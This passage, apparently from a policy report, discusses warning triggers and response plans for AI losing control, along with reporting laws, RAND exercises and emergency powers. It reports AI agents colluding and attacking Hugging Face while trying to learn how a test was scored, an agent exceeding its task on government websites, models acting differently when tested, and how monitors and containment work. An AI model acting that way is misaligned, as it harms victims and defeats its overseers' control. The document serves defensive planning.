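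How early the warning sign must appear depends on how long the response takes. Suppose that a capability doubles every four months, safeguards take six months to install, and evaluators measure the capability every two months. In the worst case, the safeguards are ready eight months after a model crosses the warning threshold. The capability doubles twice in that time, so the threshold has to be a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger began at a time horizon of 100 hours, the threshold would be 25 hours, which is beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

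A few triggers avoid most of this difficulty. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when training ends, so nobody has to judge first how dangerous the model is. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. However, such a rule delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

### If-then commitments

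Most current triggers follow the if-then model, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having risk mitigations Y in place if an AI model has capability X, called the tripwire, and to delaying its work if those mitigations aren't ready.

In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's parameters securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the parameters can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't do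 both should not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can test the tripwire directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless germ, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers could have a human expert play the part of a future AI, answering volunteers' questions by text message, and later put the same questions to real models. The cheapest and most common method is a written test of chemistry or biology. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would be a good one, since it may have memorised similar questions. A low score can also mislead if the testers didn't know how to bring out the model's full ability. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, making the safeguards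 compulsory when the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can both accept them. Someone who expects it next year gets safeguards next year if it arrives then, while someone who expects it never to arrive agrees to little more than testing. In his follow-up on possible tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) noted significant interest in the commitments from both industry leaders and governments.

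But a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants it to, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows. People can also get used to signs that once would have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, asks what warning signs a sensible person would have listed in 2020. They might have included AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments, and the essay concludes that developers should pause. The evidence doesn't require that, because deception by a weak model in a laboratory may call for research more than for a pause. Still, a government can guard against growing used to warning signs by publishing a dated list of triggers and requiring a public explanation for every change.

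### AI's share of AI research

Recursive self-improvement would probably appear first in AI companies' own research, so faster research there is the most relevant warning sign for superintelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

Anthropic's index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. If the share started at 1% and follows the S-shaped curve common to new technologies, the same rate of growth would have taken it past 50% in October and would take it to 90% by mid-February 2027. Two readings are a weak basis for a forecast,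 but they suggest that a trigger at 50% could leave only months to act.

The share of projects led by AI can also rise without AI replacing anyone. If researchers complete 100 projects a month and AI adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the total. The index would be more informative if outsiders could check which projects are counted and how they are weighted.

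OpenAI uses a milestone instead. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next milestone, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be a poor first trigger because most of the warning time might be gone by then.

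METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside check so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. It also shows why staff opinion makes a bad trigger. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had roughly doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

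Even with good access, the choice of threshold matters. At METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, a trigger set at 1.5 would have gone off, but one set at 2 would not. METR's overall range runs from 1.3 to 3, so even the lower trigger might not have gone off.

Anthropic's redactions leave the public to take much of this on trust. When the company argued in February that the risk from automated research was acceptable, it also relied substantially on evidence that isn't public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. A plan can deal with secrecy by treating a missing or unverifiable reading as a warning sign, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

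### Dangerous-capability thresholds

Developers test their own models against the thresholds in their safety policies, sometimes with outside help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its "High" cybersecurity threshold, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, and on 1 September it named Astra its first "Critical" model. It is better to trigger a plan when the developer can't rule out that a threshold has been reached than to wait for confirmation, because uncertainty then becomes a reason to act.

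The action that followed was less clear. The 2024 version of OpenAI's framework, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment and since revised, let the company continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. OpenAI began to roll out Astra two days after rating it Critical, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Restricting access may have been a reasonable response, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the model and decided what to do about the result.

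Anthropic's decisions show how much depends on judgement. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both conclusions can be true, but an outsider would need the test results to check them. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research is also in dispute. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. A government that had tied emergency powers to this threshold would need a third party to settle the question within days.

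Models may also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. Testers should therefore vary the tests and compare the results with logs of ordinary use.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

An AI agent breaking into a computer or evading a restriction is a concrete act, so this sign requires less guesswork about future abilities. The developer's monitoring staff usually see it first, but victims can notice it too. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Outsiders can detect the other signs here only if the developer cooperates.

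Outsiders still need logs and access to the model to find out why an agent acted as it did. In a July post, METR set out the questions independent researchers should answer when investigating such incidents, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August. Six weeks is a reasonable time to explain an attack but far too long to decide whether to isolate a system, so the unauthorised act itself has to trigger the alarm.

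The number of known incidents is a poor trigger because it depends on how hard the company looks. Suppose a company reviews a tenth of its logs and finds three incidents, which suggests about 30 in total. The next year it reviews every log and finds 20. Its agents have become safer, but the number of known incidents has risen almost sevenfold. A trigger based on that number would penalize the company for better monitoring. A better trigger is any single serious act, such as an agent entering an outside network or copying its own model's parameters.

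A quiet period is also weak evidence of safety. The most dangerous system may be one that understands its position and waits, so this sign works best for detecting systems that are reckless or not yet very good at hiding.

### Perplexity

The newest candidate is perplexity, which a developer calculates after pretraining by testing how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token that actually appeared, and there are *N* tokens, then

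log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*).

Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−0.99</sup> ≈ 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%). Pachocki writes that a later model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%) but doesn't know what they will be.

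He proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Developers can measure perplexity before they release a model. A better training method lowers perplexity even if the amount of computing stays the same, so this limit would catch some progress that a compute limit misses.

Perplexity has serious faults as a trigger, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. It measures only the first stage of training, so teaching a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its abilities without changing the score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they were almost three years apart. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and continue improving the model by other means.

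Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.80 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another scores 0.90 with tokens that average five. The second model predicts the text better despite its worse score per token, because its score per byte is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the first. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. OpenAI's main test data is its internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test without permission.

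Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, since part of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 37.5% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Equal drops in score may therefore represent very different gains in ability.

Pachocki's proposal also does not define the milestone or how to measure it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, perplexity is best used to prompt closer tests when a company's score falls sharply from one model to the next.

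### How to respond to false alarms

Any trigger sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off for no good reason. Suppose that in a given period there is a 2% chance that a dangerous system is emerging. A warning sign detects 90% of real cases but also appears in 10% of periods when nothing is wrong. In 1,000 such periods, there would be 20 real cases and 18 correct alarms. The other 980 periods would produce 98 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

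18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%.

Officials who expect an alarm to be right most of the time may decide to ignore this one. But whether to act depends on the costs as well. If failing to respond to a real case costs *M* and responding to a false alarm costs *F*, acting is justified when the probability *P* that the alarm is real satisfies

*P* × *M* > (1 − *P*) × *F*, or *P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At 16%, the officials should act, even though the alarm will probably prove false.

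The result depends on the base rate. If only 0.2% of periods contained a real case, the same alarm would be right less than 2% of the time, and acting would no longer be justified. The result also depends on the action. For extra monitoring, a miss might be 200 times as bad as a false alarm, so a probability of 0.5% would be enough. For a national halt to AI training, a miss might be only three times as bad, which would raise the threshold to 25%. The first alarm would justify the monitoring but not the halt.

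A second warning sign can make up the difference. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the two together raise the probability to about 62%. But independent signs are hard to find. Anthropic's index and its staff polls would both mislead if the same managers exaggerated the company's progress, so an internal figure combined with a report from a hacked company is stronger evidence than two internal figures.

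Checking a sign more often produces more false alarms. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, monthly checks would produce more than one a year on average. After several false alarms, people might stop responding, so the first action should be one they can repeat without much cost or embarrassment.

### What developers must report by law

Governments can act only on warning signs they know about. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents, though none was written as an emergency plan for superintelligence.

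| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
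| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether the law would require a report is debatable. The law also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give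 earlier warning, since a dangerous model might never reach the public.

New York's deadline is shorter, but it runs only from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation delays the report. The European deadlines come from the code, which companies sign voluntarily, but the act's general duty applies even to those that don't sign. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so this notice can arrive before anything goes wrong.

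The laws require little of the bodies that receive reports, and none requires them to start an emergency response. California's office must review each report and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York's new office must also publish annual reports. The Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, but a report doesn't oblige it to use any of these powers.

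A contingency plan should add that duty. The recipient could have 24 hours to decide whether a trigger has been met, notify the person who can order the action, and record the reasons if nobody acts. In a fast takeoff even 24 hours might be too long, so the developer should have to stop a run that has exceeded its limits before filing any report.

### A sample set of triggers

The values in the table are starting points for a government to adjust. Each order would lapse after 30 days unless the decision-maker renewed it and published the reasons, which would limit the harm from a false alarm. Evaluators with permanent access could supply the first two readings every month without starting a new investigation each time.

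| Trigger | Who confirms it | Action | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads half of a company's AI research, or its models improve at 1.5 times their earlier pace, or the company withholds the figures | Evaluators inside the company | New models may not help build their successors for 90 days | Head of the AI regulator |
| Log-perplexity falls by 0.05 from one model to the next | The same evaluators | Full tests for dangerous capabilities before any wider internal use | Head of the AI regulator |
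| A developer can't rule out its highest threshold for hacking or biological weapons | A government testing institute | Restrict access to vetted users and strengthen protection of the parameters | Head of the AI regulator |
| An agent enters an outside network or copies its own parameters without permission | The developer or the victim, from logs | Stop the run, disconnect it and preserve the evidence | The developer's duty officer, at once; only the regulator may allow a restart |
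| Two of these triggers go off within 30 days, on evidence from separate sources | The testing institute | Suspend the largest training runs and put hospitals, banks and power companies on alert | Head of government |

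## Preparing and rehearsing the response to a loss of control

When a trigger goes off, people have to find the system, work out whose it is, cut it off, warn those it might harm and repair the damage. In two incidents in 2026, some of these steps took days or months, which would be far too slow against a more capable system. Governments and companies could speed up most of the steps at little cost by deciding beforehand who acts and on what authority. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a system that has already spread around the world, so the response has to succeed before it spreads that far.

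| Step | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitoring staff; victims' security teams | Logs that agents can't alter; a contact that outsiders can reach at any hour |
| Attribute | Developers and a government technical team | Records that let a developer match an attack to its own agents within hours |
| Contain | The developer's duty officer, cloud companies, network operators | Authority to disconnect without asking first; switches that work even if the software is compromised |
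| Notify | The developer, then a national incident centre | Contact lists, and tested channels to foreign governments |
| Recover | Victims, the developer, the regulator | Clean copies of important systems; a rule on who may allow a restart |

### Two incidents and their timing

From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

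The second case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, and nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later.

If a more capable system had escaped on 11 July and doubled its number of copies every day, there would have been 32 copies when Hugging Face reported the attack and 512 when OpenAI traced it. At the same rate, copies of a system that escaped on 18 June would have outnumbered the world's computers within about five weeks, so only its ability to break into new machines would have limited its spread.

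### Detecting the system

On 16 October three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in company security. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, running it on machines that the company uses once and then discards, and routing its internet traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. Any attempt to reach an unlisted address is then a warning, so staff don't have to judge whether the agent's behaviour looks dangerous.

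The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses give staff practice and expose faults while the damage is still small. The agents in the July attack exchanged an average of nearly 60 messages and files each. An alarm triggered by the first contact between them might have gone off before most of them joined in.

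The victim of an incident can't always help detect it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems. An intrusion alarm would be little use in such a case, because the website exists to receive applications. Only the developer could have known that no person had asked for these visas, and the gap between May and August suggests that nobody had noticed and fixed the fault.

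### Attributing the attack

RAND has rehearsed the problem of attribution with current and former officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computers around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their aims are unknown.

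The players' preferred response depended heavily on the culprit. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for fighting around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China against terrorists, and China's help within days to lock down networks against a rogue AI. A government that misidentified the culprit could therefore mobilise against the country whose help it needed most. The week that passed in the game was realistic, since OpenAI also needed a week to trace the July attack.

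Developers could cut this to hours by keeping a secure record of every outside connection their agents make. A victim would send the times and addresses of an attack to a national centre, which would ask each large developer to search its records. These searches wouldn't identify a stolen model, or one that someone had downloaded and run at home. Attackers may also use several companies' models. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it.

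The American agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed. This is a sensible way to sort causes afterwards, but responders may not know in the first hour whether such a command exists, so they have to start containment before they have established the cause.

### Containing the system

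The players in RAND's exercise named several actions that make sense whoever is responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A plan can authorise these immediately and defer the choice between confronting China and cooperating with it.

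The developer acts first. Its duty officer stops the run, disconnects the machines and cancels the agent's passwords and access keys. That may be enough if the agent is still in one place, but it achieves little if the agent has already copied the model's parameters elsewhere or left behind a program that will restart it. The American agencies therefore advise companies to identify and restrict the ways an agent could do either before they begin a run.

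Cloud companies and banks might have to act next. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such an agent could rent computing power from a dozen cloud companies under false names. To cut it off, the companies would need to share account details quickly and suspend customers on suspicion. They will hesitate unless the law protects them when they suspend an innocent customer in good faith.

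Equipment that moves or controls physical processes is harder to deal with. In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected equipment but doubted that the United States could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most exposed or how to disconnect them without causing a disaster. They wanted ways to turn off particular systems, since switching everything off would endanger people who depend on water, power and medical equipment.

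Some players proposed building physical switches into machines, because compromised software might not respond to a command to stop. Others worried that putting such switches in thousands of products could threaten security and civil rights. A hacker might use them to cause the outage they were meant to prevent. A switch that someone has to operate by hand on site is safer from hackers but slower, so it suits a water plant better than a fleet of delivery robots.

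### Notifying those at risk

The Australian case shows how late notification can lead to lost evidence. If the portal's operators kept detailed logs for only 60 days, the record of what the agent did would have disappeared before anyone asked for it. The 84-day gap was also more than five times the longest first-report deadline in the American and European laws. The developer should warn a victim as soon as it knows which system its agent reached, even if it can't yet explain why.

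After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. A single federal contact would spare developers from working out which agency to call. To be useful in an emergency, that contact would also need to relay warnings to hospitals, banks and foreign governments within the hour.

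China is the most important foreign contact. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The players in all four RAND runs had wanted a back channel to China, set up early enough for both sides to become familiar with the danger before they needed the channel.

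An announced channel is little use until both countries have named the people at each end and agreed what they will tell each other. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, is a good model because operators test it every hour. The American and Chinese duty officers could exchange a daily test message and an occasional practice report of an invented incident. They also need a link that works without the ordinary internet because, as players in one run of a RAND exercise pointed out, a rogue system might have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

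The two governments will have reasons to stay silent, since an honest report could reveal how advanced a secret project is. They could begin with a short message that gives the type of system, the networks at risk and the action requested, but not the model's design. Even this might prevent one government from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

The public also needs instructions, and RAND's players disagreed about what those should be. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment that the response depended on. A government can decide at least its first message in advance, such as a request to disconnect certain devices and leave public infrastructure alone.

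### Recovering and deciding when to restart

Recovery begins with finding out whether the system has really gone. Suppose that it left 20 hidden copies and that a search has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

A second, equally good and fully independent search would raise the chance to about 95%. Real searches are unlikely to be independent, because a copy hidden well enough to escape one team may well escape another that uses the same tools. Investigators should use different methods, and victims should rebuild important machines from clean copies even if nobody has found anything suspicious.

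The victims need to know what the agent read, changed and took. Stolen passwords can let an attacker back in after the original fault is fixed, so victims should replace every password the agent could have seen. The developer has to preserve the model and its logs for investigators, which conflicts with the wish to delete everything dangerous. A practical compromise is to keep one copy on machines with no outside connection, where the regulator controls access.

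Someone then has to decide whether the developer may resume. The American agencies recommend that work start or resume only when the company's leaders are satisfied with a structured assessment of the risks. But if the company loses money every day it is halted, its leaders have a reason to accept the assessment too soon. After a serious incident, the regulator should make the final decision, and the developer should have to show in a test that it can now detect and stop the same behaviour.

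### If the system has already spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if containment failed. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, chose three options that one country might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed a threat so severe that a government might accept enormous collateral damage.

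The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse is close to full strength only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so blanketing the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and covering a tenth of it would take

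(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover.

Nobody knows how much computing equipment the pulse would destroy. At full strength it would put about 500 volts into a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. Electricity grids are more vulnerable, so the attack might do more harm to people than to an AI system with protected machines. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable, and notes that officials who know which data centres to target could cut the power instead.

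The internet would be hard to shut down because its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. The American government could try to control the companies that route most traffic, but many of the largest are probably abroad. It could more easily control the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. However, other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Disabling only the busiest would slow traffic severely but not stop it.

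Any successful shutdown of the internet would disrupt payments, public safety, industry and the armed forces. It would also leave the AI system running on every machine it had already entered, and people would have to find those machines without using the internet.

The remaining option is to release specialised AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue system and delete it. This option would do less damage than the others. The hunters could also have whole data centres to themselves, while their target had to steal its computing power. But limits tight enough to make a hunter safe might also leave it too weak to win, and without them it might become a second rogue system.

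Vermeer thinks specialised AI is relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests combining the three, with the nuclear option as an absolute last resort. The order would matter, because a specialised AI that travels through the internet can't reach its target once the internet is down. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide. He therefore puts prevention first and urges governments to plan joint action before a crisis.

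This conclusion is persuasive, but Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre. These measures are the most likely to work in the first hours, so the weakness of the last-resort options is a strong reason to spend money on early containment.

### What rehearsals have found so far

The "Robot Insurgency" runs were more useful for finding gaps than for testing solutions. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The agents had already spread worldwide by the second turn, so the exercise couldn't show whether faster containment would have prevented that. Many players thought an effective response at that point might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much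 difference each would make. This would help a government decide which to buy.

RAND has since combined observations from 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three were titled "Cyber Surprise", "Remote Control" and "Business and Civil Society". In these games, AGI advances faster than governments can adapt, and the players must plan an immediate response and longer-term measures. The scenarios involve far more than computer security, and the resulting lists of issues, tools and plans are meant for a period when public trust, the economy and technical control might all collapse. Because the lists come from the players' opinions, a government should treat them as proposals to test.

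Players' beliefs about time can change their whole response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which some players thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. These players favoured aggressive action that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who expect to need shortcuts should agree on them beforehand, while there is still time to add safeguards.

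AI companies are holding exercises of their own. In October 2026, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, which they expected to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders thought a major event would occur within six to 12 months. The planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws that would follow.

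This preparation mostly concerns what happens to the companies after a catastrophe, and does little to help hospitals during one. The companies may also be practising technical responses in private. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. Regulators could find out more by joining a drill in which a victim, a cloud company and a government incident centre also play their own roles. They should record how long each step takes, fix the slowest one and repeat the drill.

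### Who may order a shutdown

A duty officer can stop an AI run only if the company has given them the authority. Safety councils and boards can take much longer to decide. According to *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition*, Google's policy in 2025 was for corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. That may be fast enough for a capability that grows slowly. For an escape, the council should approve the plan before the alarm and review the officer's decision afterwards.

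Governments have some powers to act when a company can't or won't, but nobody designed them for this purpose.

| Who | What they could order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | An immediate stop to its own systems | No control over copies elsewhere |
| The European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal of a model in the EU | Designed for regulation, so possibly too slow |
| The American president | Closure or takeover of communications facilities, under the Communications Act of 1934 | Requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war |
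| American governors | Broad emergency measures, depending on the state | No authority outside the state |

The Super Intelligence Force doesn't appear in the table because its powers are unclear. Trump created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement didn't specify the group's authority, and that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the White House accord with AI companies. The name can mislead because a September executive order directs agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

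The Force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It is also expected to consider how the government could respond better to incidents under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That review could produce a useful list of who has the power to order which actions. If it finds that nobody can order a private company to disconnect a system within hours, Congress would have to grant that power.

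Representatives Lieu and Moran have introduced a bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI. Curi reports that the idea has bipartisan support and some backing from industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. The switch could still be valuable for the systems that large companies run in their own data centres, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

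The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations, prosecutions and civil cases that involve AI. Prosecutors may deter reckless companies, but a court case won't stop a system that is already spreading. Several bodies are now responsible for parts of the problem, so the president should name one official who can order a shutdown and a deputy who can act if that official can't be reached.

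### Limiting emergency powers before anyone needs them

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that legislatures should limit emergency powers over AI before a crisis. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These laws may let a governor who declares an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Public fear could encourage misuse of these powers. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it moderately or significantly likely.

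Cato's main precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the debate more partisan.

Cato wants governors to base any declaration of an AI emergency on verifiable findings, such as an independent technical body's conclusion that an AI system has disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or a company's warning would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, perhaps 14 days, and each renewal would need new evidence. The law would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones, including the seizure of property.

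The time limit and the list of powers are good protections that wouldn't delay the first response, but the demand for independent findings could. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and an outside body might need longer. Legislators could solve this by letting the governor issue a 72-hour order as soon as a developer or victim provides logs of an AI system acting outside its operator's control. The governor would then need the independent finding to extend the order.

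A complete ban on seizing property would also cause trouble if the owner of a data centre refused to disconnect it. But a governor who can take over any data centre could seize the most powerful AI systems in the state and use them, an outcome the plan should prevent. A narrower power would let officials disconnect specified machines, forbid them to run or copy anything on those machines, and entitle the owner to compensation if the order proved mistaken.

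### Plans that reassure but wouldn't work

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that couldn't be carried out "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters that they have little experience of and no proven way to control. The plans reassure the public and win permission for risky projects, and the people who write them may sincerely believe in them.

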